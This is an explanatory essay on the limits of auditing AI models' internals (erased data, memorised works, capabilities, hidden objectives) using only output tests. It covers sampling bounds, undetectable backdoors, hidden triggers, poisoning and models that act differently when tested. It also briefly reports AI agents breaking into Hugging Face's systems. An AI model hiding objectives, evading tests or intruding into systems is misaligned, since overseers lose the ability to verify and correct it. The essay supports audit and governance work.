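# Auditing requirements about a model's internals using only output-based tests

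## Which rules make demands about what is inside a model?

*Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) uses a definition from a recent MIT Press book, in which an AI audit is a systematic evaluation of an AI system against a claim, an expectation or a standard. Regulators, courts and companies use audits to learn whether a model meets a rule. Many rules concern behaviour, such as what a chatbot may tell a user or how much more often a hiring tool may reject one group than another. Others require that a person's data is gone from a model, that the model does not store a protected work, that it lacks a dangerous capability, or that it has no hidden objective, meaning a goal that shapes its behaviour and that it does not disclose. These are internal requirements, which are rules about what a model contains or how it computes rather than what it outputs.

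Auditors mostly have to check such requirements from outside. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), the evaluator in most current third-party evaluations can send queries and read the replies but cannot inspect what happens inside the model.

### Weights, activations and outputs

The model behind a chatbot is a neural network, stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, a program feeds text through the network, compares the network's predictions with the words that actually come next, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the predictions. The weights usually stay fixed after release.

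When a user sends a question, software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. Leaving out most of the detail, each layer computes

$$h_{n+1} = f(W_n h_n)$$

where *h* is the list of numbers coming in, *W* is that layer's share of the weights and *f* is a simple fixed function. *W* is the same for every user and every question. The values of *h* differ with each input. They are the activations, and they disappear when the computation ends unless somebody records them. The last layer yields a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again, and the text that builds up this way is the output.

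A company can delete a customer from a mailing list by finding the row in its database and erasing it. It can't delete the same customer from a trained model this way, because the model consists of billions of unlabelled numbers, each of which training adjusted in response to enormous amounts of other text.

### The model and the system around it

Chatbot users rarely interact with just the model. The company may put standing instructions (a system prompt) before the user's text, attach a database the model can search, and run filters that block certain questions or answers. How a rule about a model's contents applies depends on which of these count as part of the model.

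In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents for definitions, and found that the definitions were inconsistent. They propose defining a model as its trained parameters (the weights) and its architecture (the specification needed to run them). They define a system as one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and the configuration that connects the parts. System prompts and look-up databases therefore fall outside the model. Filters are harder to classify, because some are hand-written rules and others are small trained networks with their own weights. Activations also fall outside the model because they are temporary results of a calculation, but a rule about how a model computes is partly a rule about activations.

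Recital 97 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, draws a similar line. It treats models as essential components of systems. A model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface.

A dispute in Italy shows why the distinction between a service and its underlying model matters. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the way OpenAI had collected and processed personal data to train the underlying model, GPT-3.5. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosure mechanisms. Sun and colleagues point out that these remedies applied only to the service, while the personal data may already have been embedded in the model. Companies can also use the distinction to defend themselves. Clearview AI, which built a facial recognition system from up to three billion images, told regulators that its algorithm was a neutral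 component, separate from the database of numerical face descriptions.

### Four kinds of access

What an auditor can learn depends on what the developer shares. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sorts access into types whose names have since become common.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends inputs and sees outputs, nothing else | Run test sets; write attacks by hand or search for them by trial and error |
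| Grey-box | Also sees some intermediate values, such as token probabilities or activations, but not the full weights | Steer attacks by the token probabilities; study whatever activations the developer shares |
| White-box | Reads weights and activations, computes gradients (how the output shifts when a number changes slightly), fine-tunes a copy (trains it further) | Run much more efficient attacks; study internal mechanisms; bring out dormant abilities |
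| Outside-the-box | Sees training data, code, logs, documents and staff | Check the data and the method; design better-aimed tests |

Grey-box access covers a range. For its experiments on language models, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) divides this range into steps: the reply text alone, then word probabilities, then the network's layers one at a time from the output inward. Casper and colleagues use the term "de facto white-box access" for a level near the other end of the range, where the auditor can run any procedure on the model but cannot copy its weights.

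Outside-the-box access is separate from these levels of access, since an auditor may read every training document and still be unable to query the model. Something close to that happened in 2026, after autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only external investigation was by three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. Regulators can sometimes ask for more. The European Commission, for example, can request access to source code under Article 92 of the AI Act.

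### What it means to certify

Here, certifying a property means stating that it holds, bounding the chance of error, and listing the assumptions used. A finding such as "we tested the model and saw no problem" is not a certification because it gives neither an error bound nor a list of assumptions.

*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) gives a clear example of a claim about a model's outputs. It involves a fixed model *M*, a procedure that generates test inputs *x*, and an evaluation rule φ that assigns 1 or 0 to each pair of input and output. The rule might return 1 whenever a reply contains somebody's home address. The claim to certify is about the average of φ(*x*, *M*(*x*)) over the generated inputs, for instance that it is below one in a thousand. An auditor can estimate that average from a sample. The assumptions are few and easy to state: the inputs came from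 the stated procedure, the replies came from *M*, and nobody has changed *M* since. These assumptions can still fail, and one of the audit tasks that Goyal and colleagues simulate is catching a developer who reports the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor sent.

Internal requirements do not have this form, because no φ computed from a reply can establish that the data is gone from the weights. To infer a model's contents from a certified average, the auditor must also assume something about how those contents show up in outputs, and most of the difficulty is in justifying that assumption.

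### Rules on outputs, on process and on internals

An output rule limits what a model or system may produce. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, gives a clear example. A developer has told the model that it is a library assistant and can output any book at full length. When a user asks for the whole text of a children's story, the model should decline and offer a summary. Anyone who can chat with the model can test whether it complies.

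A process rule requires the developer to do something. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in late 2026 a White House body called the SI Force gave the same class of developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. An inspector can check compliance with either requirement from paperwork, without examining a model.

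An internal rule about the children's story would require that the model's weights contain no copy of it. The text can still be recoverable from the weights even if the model satisfies the output rule by declining every request for it and the developer files every report on time.

Real rules often combine different types of requirement. New York City, for example, requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. This is a requirement about process, but the auditor measures a pattern in the tools' outputs.

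### Four internal requirements

The requirement to delete personal data has the strongest legal basis. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which is binding law, gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances. Applied to a trained model, this right would mean that the weights no longer contain the person's data. It is less settled whether a model trained on personal data still contains personal data in the legal sense, a question the European Data Protection Board has addressed in an opinion.

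Copyright holders bring demands about stored works to court. They argue that a model has memorised a protected text, which someone can reproduce from the model, and that the weights therefore amount to an unlicensed copy. A Munich court accepted an argument of this kind for song lyrics in *GEMA v OpenAI*. Such a ruling binds the parties, but courts elsewhere may decide differently.

Legislators have proposed requiring that models lack certain capabilities. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which has not become law (ABC News, *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI*, 2026). According to the sponsors' summary, the bill would outlaw any system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" capabilities at or above human level across a broad range of tasks.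 A new federal agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as subverting shutdown commands. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, is less strict. Hashim and colleagues say it would let the government require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow.

The clearest demand that a model have no hidden objectives is a commitment by OpenAI. The company states under the heading "No other objectives" that its assistant must not adopt or pursue any goal beyond those its instructions entail, and it names revenue, self-preservation and accumulating resources among the forbidden goals. OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that this is hard to observe. It lists the section among commitments that go "beyond directly measurable model behavior", and notes that a model can produce the right outputs in training for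 unintended reasons.

Government action on hidden objectives has mostly consisted of proposals. A bill described on the *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act* page from the Office of Rep. Sherman would fund methods for detecting and preventing AI systems that set their own goals. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* calls for tests of whether models in government use covertly favour their developer, and adds that the executive branch has no incentive to look for a model loyal to the executive. The closest binding laws are in California and New York, where the definitions of a safety incident cover a model that uses deceptive techniques to evade its developer's controls, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. These are reporting laws. They require discovered deception to be reported, but do not specify how to establish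 that a model is free of it.

### Showing presence and showing absence

If an auditor types the first line of a song and the model returns the other forty lines word for word, that one query shows that the song is in the weights, provided the text did not come from the prompt or from a database attached to the system. If the model returns something else, the song may be absent from the weights. It may also be there, but a different prompt was needed, a filter blocked the lyrics, or training taught the model to decline.

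A single revealing output can prove that something is present in a model, but proving that it is absent requires ruling out such an output for every input. Casper and colleagues argue that there are too many possible inputs to test them all, so evaluators have to guess which ones matter. Black-box tests have proved unreliable at finding failures that ordinary test sets miss, including behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A black-box auditor also cannot examine a filter separately from the model behind it, so a clean reply may be evidence only about the filter.

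Even if a model never revealed an ability under any prompt, that would not show that it meets a requirement about its internals, because it might regain the ability after a little further training. The words "can easily be modified to exhibit" in the Sanders–Casar summary are meant to cover this case. An auditor therefore has to make two inferences, from the prompts tried to all prompts and from behaviour to what is inside the model. Random sampling helps with the first, at least for prompts like those in the sample, but testing more prompts of the same kind does not help with the second.

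The asymmetry is weaker for some requirements than for others. A long verbatim passage is close to conclusive evidence of memorization, and a difficult task completed without help is close to conclusive evidence of a capability. A correct personal detail is weaker evidence that the model stores it, since a model can guess a common surname or a likely home town. A single output is the weakest evidence when the requirement concerns objectives. In one of OpenAI's examples of a violation, the assistant urges a user who is short of money to buy a subscription. The text of the reply breaks the rule, but the reply could come from a goal of raising revenue, a misreading of the question, or a sales instruction in the system prompt.

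Negative results about objectives are also hard to interpret, because a test can miss an objective that the model has. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams searched a model known to have a hidden objective. A team with access to the weights and training data found it, but the team with only black-box access did not.

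## How much can any number of output tests prove?

A black-box auditor checking an internal requirement faces three obstacles. First, a model can contain something that never affects any output. Second, it can contain something that affects so few outputs that a feasible number of tests will miss them all. Third, even if a revealing input exists and the auditor is free to send any input, finding it may take more computation than anyone has. Extra testing helps only with the second obstacle, for which the number of tests needed is easy to calculate.

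### Two models with the same outputs

Suppose model A was never trained on a patient's hospital record, and model B is A plus a block of spare weights that hold the record's text. The connection from this block to the rest of the network is set to zero, so B gives the same answer as A to every question, including questions about the patient and about whether B stores the record.

An auditor now runs a test. It can be as long as the auditor likes, it can include random questions, and each question can depend on the earlier replies. At the end the auditor declares the record present or absent. A and B give the same replies with the same probabilities at every step, so

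$$P(\text{verdict "present"} \mid A) = P(\text{verdict "present"} \mid B)$$

If a test wrongly flags model A, which meets the requirement, 5% of the time, it also flags model B, which violates the requirement but produces the same outputs, only 5% of the time. The auditor would do equally well by flagging models at random 5% of the time, without sending any queries. Seeing token probabilities doesn't help if B matches those too. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a formal theory of the limits of evaluation, states the general principle that identical behaviour gives every evaluator identical observations.

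But B does contain the record. Anyone who opens the file can read the record, and changing the zero to another number could make it appear in the outputs. Under a rule about the model's weights, only A complies.

B is an artificial example, but networks with matching outputs and different internals are easy to get. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that every neural network has a counterpart of similar size, one layer deeper, that gives the same output on every input. The counterpart responds differently to further training, because gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves its weights unchanged whatever it is supposed to learn. A rule about what a model "can easily be modified" to do could treat the two networks differently, but an auditor could not use output tests to determine which one they had.

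To get around this problem, the auditor might assume that any model storing a record will complete the record's first line correctly at least once in a thousand attempts. A long run of failed attempts would then be evidence that the model doesn't store the record. But the outputs of A and B can't support this assumption, because they are the same whether it is true or false. The auditor needs other evidence for it, such as from the training process, the weights, or experiments on similar models whose contents are known.

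Better elicitation (prompting, tooling or training meant to bring out a model's full ability) doesn't remove the need for an assumption. *Position* (2026), a paper on behavioural testing in AI governance, argues that a model that suppresses a property during evaluation can behave the same way there as a model without it. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026), which applies similar reasoning to whether a model is aligned, adds that activations can distinguish two such models if they compute the same answers in different ways.

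### What a clean run of tests rules out

In practice nobody can establish that two models agree on every input, because testers can run only finitely many tests. Edward Moore proved in 1956 that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, other machines would have given the same results, even though some further experiment would tell them apart. *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (Fields, 2012) explains that this is because the rules an observer infers from a finite record might be all the rules of a small machine or some of the rules of a larger one. Observation can therefore establish a minimum number of internal states for a system, but not a maximum.

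Statistics offers something weaker than certainty. Suppose the auditor draws test inputs at random by a fixed procedure, and the model fails on a share *p* of them. A failure here is any output that counts against the model, such as a line from the hospital record. The chance that *n* independent tests all come back clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate still compatible with a clean run at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5% and solve:

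$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Medical statisticians have long used this "rule of three". Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who report that an operation has never gone wrong in a series of more than 30 patients. If an AI model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the rule gives an upper limit of 0.03% on its failure rate, because a model with a higher rate would pass them all less than one time in twenty.

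Whether a failure rate of 0.03% is low enough depends on how heavily people use the model. At a billion requests a day, that rate would allow 300,000 failures daily if real requests resembled the test inputs.

The same calculation run backwards gives the number of tests needed to meet a trigger for hidden behaviour. If the trigger appears in a share ε of test inputs, *m* tests all miss it with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−*m*ε). To keep the chance of missing it below η, it is enough to run

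$$m = \frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{\varepsilon}$$

tests. For a trigger that appears once in a thousand inputs and a 5% chance of missing it, this comes to 2,996 tests. For a trigger that appears once in a million, it comes to about 3 million, or 4.6 million if the auditor will accept only a 1% chance. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, words the formula as the number of tests an auditor needs, but the proof shows that this number suffices. The exact minimum is very slightly lower (2,995 in the once-in-a-thousand case).

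Existing test sets are much smaller than this. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examined eight widely used ones, the largest of which had 2,100 prompts. AdvBench, a well-known set of harmful requests, has 520, so a perfect score on it leaves a failure rate of up to 0.57%, or one in 174. Kaur also calculated how often a model with a given failure rate would pass with no failures at all:

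| True failure rate | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

These figures assume that the tests are independent, but real test sets often contain many rewordings of the same few requests, and a model that refuses one wording will tend to refuse the others. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*k* − 1)ρ, where *k* is the average number of prompts in a family of rewordings and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. Ten thousand prompts then provide about as much information as 2,900 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.03% to about 0.1%. Kaur warns that this is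 only an approximation, but any positive correlation makes it easier to pass every test by luck.

Auditors also need to say whether they are counting prompts or responses. In the model card for Claude 2, as Kaur recounts, Anthropic reported that four of 328 held-out prompts drew at least one response judged more harmful than a refusal. The company had sampled five responses to each prompt. Users receive individual responses, but the published numbers give only a failure rate per prompt, which is between 0.33% and 3.09% at 95% confidence.

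Better-aimed tests can provide far more evidence than additional random ones. Suppose an expert team's attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails against the model under audit, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. By Kaur's calculation, an ordinary test set would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide as much evidence when distinguishing a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. The 90% and 10% are illustrative, and an auditor would have to measure both. Measuring the first requires a reference model known to have the problem. Kaur found that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how well their tests do on them. If the campaign also succeeded against 85% of safe models, its result would provide little evidence. A campaign of a hundred prompts counts as one trial if each prompt is based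 on the last reply.

### When test inputs differ from real use

So far, *p* and ε have been shares of the auditor's test inputs. Users may send something quite different. Srivastava asks how badly an auditor can then misjudge a model's average harm in real use. The setup compares a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves identically except when the input contains a trigger. The auditor is passive, which means that the test inputs are random draws from a fixed test distribution. Whatever formula the auditor uses to turn replies into an estimate, the expected error for at least one of the two models is at least

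$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

where

- *m* is the number of tests;
- ε is the share of test inputs that contain the trigger;
- δ is the share of inputs in real use that contain it;
- *L* is the difference in average harm between inputs with the trigger and inputs without it, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The proof considers the case where no test contains the trigger, which has probability (1 − ε)ᵐ. The replies then look the same whichever model the auditor has. The true average harms of the two models differ by δ*L*, so an estimate on the wrong side of the midpoint is off by at least δ*L*/2. When the replies look the same, the estimate is on the wrong side at least half the time, averaged over the two models, so the expected error is at least δ*L*/4.

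Suppose a trigger appears in one test input in a million but in half of all real inputs, and it raises the harm from 0 to 1. Then ε = 10⁻⁶, δ = 0.5 and *L* = 1. After 100,000 tests the bound is 0.125 × 0.905, or about 0.11, which is a large error when the true answer is either 0 or 0.5. The bound is also cautious, since an auditor who learned nothing and always answered 0.25 would be off by 0.25 for both models. After three million tests the bound drops to about 0.006.

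The bound is large because ε and δ differ. If the auditor could draw test inputs from real traffic, ε would equal δ, and the trigger would turn up within the first few tests. The two can differ even if nobody has planted anything. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that is tested on data with very little snow and sold to someone who lives where it snows constantly.

Kaur makes the same point without a formula, arguing that a clean result on one distribution places no limit on failures under another unless the auditor assumes some link between them. Kaur also compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries to see how much test prompts and real inputs differ in practice. On a standard measure of text similarity, the test prompts scored 0.18 against one another but only 0.057 against the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison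 does not show whether the test prompts resemble actual attacks.

An auditor can also be adaptive, choosing each query in light of the replies so far and ignoring the test distribution. Srivastava's bound for this case is far weaker:

$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-m\varepsilon)$$

With the same numbers, the bound for adaptive auditors is about 0.0000002, roughly half a million times smaller than the passive bound. The proof places the triggers at random among all possible inputs, so every query has the same small chance of hitting one, however the auditor chooses it. But users then hit triggers just as rarely on average, and missing a one-in-a-million fault barely changes an estimate of average harm. According to the paper's abstract, no black-box evaluator can reliably estimate the risk of such models when *m*ε is small. For adaptive auditors, the information-theoretic proof supports this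 claim only in a very weak sense.

To get a large gap against an adaptive auditor, Srivastava has to make the cryptographic assumption that trapdoor one-way functions exist. Anyone with the description of such a function can compute it, but nobody can feasibly reverse it without a secret key. If whoever supplies the inputs in real use holds the key, every real input can contain the trigger (δ = 1), while an auditor with realistic computing power does hardly better than guessing. The auditor must also be unable to compute the function in the forward direction, because otherwise the auditor could easily make triggers.

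*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) studies how much a platform can alter its model while still giving the answers it gave the auditor. It finds that when the model's capacity is large, no strategy for choosing audit questions beats choosing them at random.

Srivastava also has a theorem for auditors with white-box access, who use a probe to read the model's internal state and flag inputs that trigger the hidden behaviour. The probe's quality is γ = sensitivity + specificity − 1, where sensitivity is the share of triggered inputs it flags and specificity is the share of other inputs it doesn't flag. The number of samples needed grows with 1/γ² and with the inverse square of the error the auditor will tolerate, but doesn't depend on how rare the trigger is in the test set. With 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, about 23,000 samples of real use are enough to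 estimate the trigger's frequency to within one percentage point at 95% confidence.

The theorem assumes that the auditor already knows the probe's sensitivity and has samples of real use. Measuring the sensitivity requires examples of the behaviour the auditor is looking for. Anyone with samples of real use could run the model on them and average the harm without a probe, so much of the advantage seems to come from the samples rather than from seeing inside the model.

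Part of the proof also appears to be wrong. It uses a formula meant to correct the harm estimates for the probe's mistakes. If every input caused a harm of exactly 1, and the probe had 90% specificity and 70% sensitivity, the formula would give an estimate of 1.33. The estimate of how often the trigger occurs is sound, but the theorem's exact sample size, which has a constant of 18, is unreliable.

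### Triggers that nobody can feasibly find

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on applications it has kept back and finds it as accurate as promised. But the company has planted a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the model's decision. The company can get any loan approved by altering a few insignificant digits of the application, and could sell this service to applicants.

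The result for black-box auditors covers every procedure for training a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories). If one-way functions exist, as almost all of modern cryptography assumes, a dishonest trainer can produce a backdoored version of the classifier such that no efficient algorithm can find an input on which it differs from the clean one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Observing the backdoor in use doesn't help much either, because somebody who has seen many inputs that trigger it still can't make a new one.

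Unlike A and B, the backdoored and clean classifiers give different outputs on some inputs. An auditor with unlimited computing power would eventually find such an input, but a real auditor could send queries for centuries without finding one.

For white-box auditors the result is much narrower. Goldwasser and colleagues proved it for two simple kinds of model:

- **Random Fourier features.** These networks have one hidden layer, whose weights come from a random draw and stay fixed while training sets only the output layer. The proof assumes that certain lattice problems are hard to solve.
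- **Random one-hidden-layer ReLU networks.** These use a different simple function in the hidden layer. The proof assumes the hardness of a statistical problem called sparse PCA.

In both cases an auditor who has all the weights and all the training data still can't tell a backdoored network from a clean one. The trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

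Chatbots differ from these networks because gradient descent adjusts the weights in all their layers. The paper leaves open whether a backdoor could stay undetectable through that kind of training. It also doesn't claim that its general black-box backdoor is invisible to someone reading the weights, who might well notice the added mechanism but still couldn't find an input that triggers it.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) showed in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a user can sometimes disable or weaken a backdoor without detecting it or seeing the model's weights. Whether this works depends on the true answers the model is supposed to learn, not on the model itself. This defense might satisfy a bank, but it would not meet a rule that the model must contain no backdoor, because the original model is unchanged.

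### Do worst-case results apply to ordinary models?

All of these proofs assume the worst case, a model that is as hard as possible to audit. Srivastava acknowledges that the bounds do not imply that typical trained models contain hidden triggers. One could reasonably object that a developer with nothing to hide will produce a model whose failures are easier to detect, because if some prompts extract dangerous instructions, others will nearly succeed, and those near misses will serve as a warning.

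In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that a reply to each test query would show the unwanted behaviour, not just whether one reply showed it. Queries that the model almost always refused often had a small chance of producing that behaviour. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as the number of queries grew, so the researchers fitted a line to the ten highest and extended it. From test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time.

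This method is much better than the rule of three, which ignores near misses. But most of the experiments used token probabilities as well as plain outputs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also needs access to the model's internals, because it estimates rare harms by sampling from versions of the model made unsafe by altering its activations. The forecasts also assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. They would not work against a sharp trigger, where the probability of the behaviour is close to zero on every input without the trigger and close to one with it, because the test set would contain no near misses.

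Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives another argument for the objection. Many known attacks on language models work by poisoning, in which an attacker adds examples to the training data that teach the model to respond to a trigger. Kaneko considers attacks in which the secret rule defining the trigger enters only through the labels on those examples. A training procedure that installs such a rule has, in effect, learned it from examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it this way.

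Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters matched the theory. The attacker's and defender's success rose together when the secret rule was simple, and both stayed at chance when the rule was cryptographically hard.

So this kind of poisoning does not produce an unlearnable backdoor. However, the result is of limited use to a black-box auditor, who lacks the weights and the supply of labelled triggers that Kaneko's defender has. It is also about reconstructing the trigger rule, which is a different task from detecting that a backdoor exists. And it does not cover backdoors that enter through the weights or the random numbers used in training, including those in the 2022 proofs.

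A trigger doesn't require an attacker. If a model can tell when it is being tested and behaves differently then, real use is the trigger, with ε near zero and δ near one. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) treats the difference between a model's behaviour in tests and in deployment as a quantity for auditors to estimate. It recommends estimating this mainly from behaviour, because outside auditors seldom have access to anything else.

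The objection is persuasive for estimating how often an honestly built model will misbehave, but much weaker for internal requirements. Calling a model ordinary is already a claim about its internals, and B would look ordinary from outside. A developer who must pass an output test also has a reason to clean up the outputs, which is often easier than changing what the model contains. *Frontier AI Auditing* reserves the term "treaty-grade verification" for conclusions that hold up even if the audited company takes every opportunity to deceive, so the worst case is the right one to study for that standard.

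### What output tests certify well

Output tests are good at certifying a model's average behaviour on a stated distribution of inputs, as long as the model does not change. If the harm rate is 1%, requiring 299 clean prompts keeps the chance of wrongly passing the model below 5%. A stricter regulator might start from even odds and consider releasing an unsafe model a hundred times worse than an unnecessary delay. Kaur calculates that this regulator would need 915 clean prompts to conclude that the harm rate is 0.5% rather than 1%. If both rates were a hundred times lower, the regulator would need about 92,000.

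A run with no failures can be stronger evidence than a run with one. With 520 prompts and the same choice between failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, zero failures favour the lower rate more strongly than exactly one failure favours either rate. Comparing two models is harder. An auditor needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between one that fails 1% of the time and one that fails 0.5% of the time.

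The rule of three no longer applies once some tests fail, but other bounds do. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposed certification framework for AI regulation, uses Hoeffding's inequality. With confidence 1 − α, the true failure rate is at most

$$\hat{p} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

where *p̂* is the observed rate. This holds for any number of failures, but it is conservative. For 10,000 tests with no failures it gives 1.2% at 95% confidence, forty times the figure from the rule of three. The framework's developers accept that this could force companies to retrain or abandon models that are in fact safe enough. They also point out that the probability α of a wrong certificate never disappears, and that the law has to make room for it.

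A certificate of this kind might state, with 95% confidence, that a particular model version reveals somebody's home address in at most 0.03% of its replies to prompts drawn at random from one month's customer traffic. It should also have an expiry date. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this a validity period and says auditors should revisit their findings when the system changes. A black-box auditor can't confirm that the version in use is still the one that passed, because different weights could have given the same replies. Cryptographic proofs about model behaviour are one way to check this.

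## Can outputs show that a model no longer holds deleted data?

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation to erase a person's data on request without undue delay if one of several grounds applies. A person who wonders whether a chatbot still holds their data can usually do little more than question it. In *Models in the dark*, Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) warn that people who rely on this method may wrongly conclude that a model doesn't store their data.

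### What regulators ask for

Article 17 applies to a model's weights only if the weights hold personal data. The Irish data protection authority put that question to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the EU's national authorities. According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the answer varies from model to model. Personal data can remain "absorbed" in the weights even if nobody designed the model to reveal it. A model designed to give out personal data from its training, such as one tuned on recordings of somebody's voice to imitate it, can't be anonymous. Any other model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for every person in that data:

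- that somebody could extract personal data about them directly from the model;
- that queries would produce such data, whether or not the user was looking for it.

The assessment has to cover all means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, and account for unplanned reuse or disclosure of the model.

Output tests cover only leaks that come through queries. The EDPB wants regulators to consider direct access to the model too, because measures applied to outputs may do nothing to prevent direct extraction. Model B from the previous section would pass every query test even though its hidden hospital record could be extracted directly. Even for queries, the opinion sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant", so an auditor has none to certify against. The EDPB treats a passed test as evidence of resistance only to the attacks it covered.

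The burden of proof partly makes up for the limits of output tests. If a regulator can't confirm from the developer's documents that the anonymisation measures were effective, it can conclude, without having to find the data, that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

In its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, put out for consultation in July 2026, the EDPB concedes that, with current technology, personal data "cannot be easily deleted" from a trained model. If a developer has accidentally collected sensitive data, such as health data, and it appears in outputs, the EDPB says the developer should block it immediately, for instance with a filter. In the longer term, the developer should consider machine unlearning, which means changing the trained model to remove the data's influence. The EDPB adds that unlearning might replace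 filters or retraining if it could one day guarantee deletion.

*Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a law-firm commentary from Privacy World, objects that a filter leaves the data in the weights. The EDPB borrowed its leniency on accidental collection from a court ruling on search engines, but a search engine can verifiably remove one person's result on request. On Privacy World's reading, compliance amounts to keeping a good record of diligence, which would turn a requirement about the model's internals into a rule about process.

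The other draft, the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), treats anonymity as relative, so the same information can be anonymous for one organisation and personal data for another. Applied to AI, this could mean that a model is anonymous for customers who can only query it and personal data for the company that holds its weights. Output tests would then help a regulator assess only whether the model is anonymous for the customers. The draft doesn't interpret laws that require erasure of the original data, so it doesn't change what Article 17 requires. IAPP's *EDPB releases reports on CEF, anonymization stakeholder workshop* quotes a finding by national authorities, not specific to AI, that some organisations answered erasure requests with "inefficient anonymisation techniques" instead of deletion.

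In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has sometimes ordered companies to delete whole models. According to Mintz's *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024), another law-firm account, it first did so in a 2019 settlement with Cambridge Analytica, over data collected illegally from Facebook users. A 2021 settlement gave Everalbum ninety days to destroy any models "developed in whole or in part using" illegally collected user data. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* describes how other enforcers and litigants have since invoked the remedy. The FTC may be losing interest in it. Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies* quotes Commissioner Mark Meador as saying that such deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures", though he did not rule them out. European regulators can also order a model erased if that is proportionate.

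An order like Everalbum's covers models based on how they were trained, so nobody has to find the data in the weights. Enforcing it depends on records of which data went into which model. An outsider can see that a service has stopped responding, but cannot tell whether copies of the model remain. Other companies may also have adapted the model or merged it into their own. Grasshoff and colleagues call these descendants "models in the dark", because companies in an AI supply chain seldom know of anyone more than one step away.

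### Exact and approximate unlearning

Deleting a whole model to remove one person's data is drastic, so researchers have looked for ways to remove only that data. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu et al., 2025) divides these methods into exact and approximate ones.

Training involves chance, for example in the starting weights and the order of the data. A training algorithm *A* applied to a dataset *D* therefore gives a probability distribution over models, written *A*(*D*). Let *D*_f be the data to forget and *D*_r the data that remains. Unlearning is exact if the new model *w*′ follows the distribution that training on the remaining data alone would give:

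$$w' \sim A(D_r)$$

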